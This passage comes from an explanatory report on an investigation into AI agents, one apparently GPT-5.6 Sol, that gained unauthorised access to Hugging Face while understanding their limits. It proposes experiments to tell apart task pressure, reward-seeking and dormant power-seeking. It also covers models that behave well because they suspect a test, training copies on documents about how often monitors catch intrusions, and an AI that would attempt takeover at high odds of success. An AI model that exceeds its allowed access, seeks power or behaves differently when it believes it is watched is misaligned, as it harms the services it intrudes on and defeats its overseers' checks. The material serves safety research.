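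The investigation could not establish where the willingness to ignore limits came from. Its terms excluded how training had produced the behaviour and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The investigators had no access to the main model, so they couldn't rerun the same situation with one thing changed. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, to analyse the records, and did not check in detail how the motives had been sorted. OpenAI could also remove confidential material from the report, though the investigators say it removed nothing else important to their conclusions.

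### An experiment to tell the explanations apart

If the agents' aim came from their task, then solvable tasks, or accurate information about the scorer, should have prevented the attack, however easy Hugging Face was to enter. Researchers could test this by giving one model, with no further training, many tasks in a sealed simulation where it could obtain unauthorised access. They would vary how easy the access was to get and, separately, whether it would help with the task, while keeping the instructions and time pressure the same.

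They would also need to measure ability by telling the model, in separate runs, to obtain the access and recording how often it succeeded. Otherwise they might mistake a model that can't find the opportunity for one that declines it. They would then repeat everything with versions from earlier in training.

| Explanation | When access gets easier but doesn't help with the task | When access gets easier and helps with the task | Earlier versions of the model |
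|---|---|---|---|
| Gain in ability alone | No change in attempts | No change in attempts, but more succeed | Equally willing, less successful |
| Instruction followed too far | Few or no attempts | More attempts | Willing once they care enough about finishing |
| Reward-seeking created by training | Attempts only if it thinks the grader rewards them | More attempts if it thinks they will raise its score | Less willing |
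| Dormant wish for power | More attempts | More attempts | Willing if they already had the wish |

The column for access that doesn't help with the task matters most, because an AI that aims only to finish its work has no reason to take such access, however easy it is to get. The last column shows when a disposition appeared. A disposition to seek power could be both dormant and a product of training, so the explanations in the table can overlap. Further runs could repeat the prohibition in plainer words. If the attempts then stopped, the model had probably misunderstood its limits, unlike the Hugging Face agents, which understood theirs.

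A model may suspect that an easy opportunity is a test and behave well for that reason. Højmark and colleagues suggest that their method could help with other dispositions that are hard to measure because models recognise tests. Researchers could train one copy of the model on invented documents in which a monitoring system catches nearly every intrusion, and another on documents in which it catches almost none. They could train a third copy on unrelated documents to check whether the extra training itself changes the model's behaviour.

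Good behaviour in such an experiment would be evidence only for the odds of success the model believed it had, and for lower odds. The weakly ambitious AI in the threshold example would pass every test at a 90 percent chance of success and still attempt a takeover at 99.9 percent.
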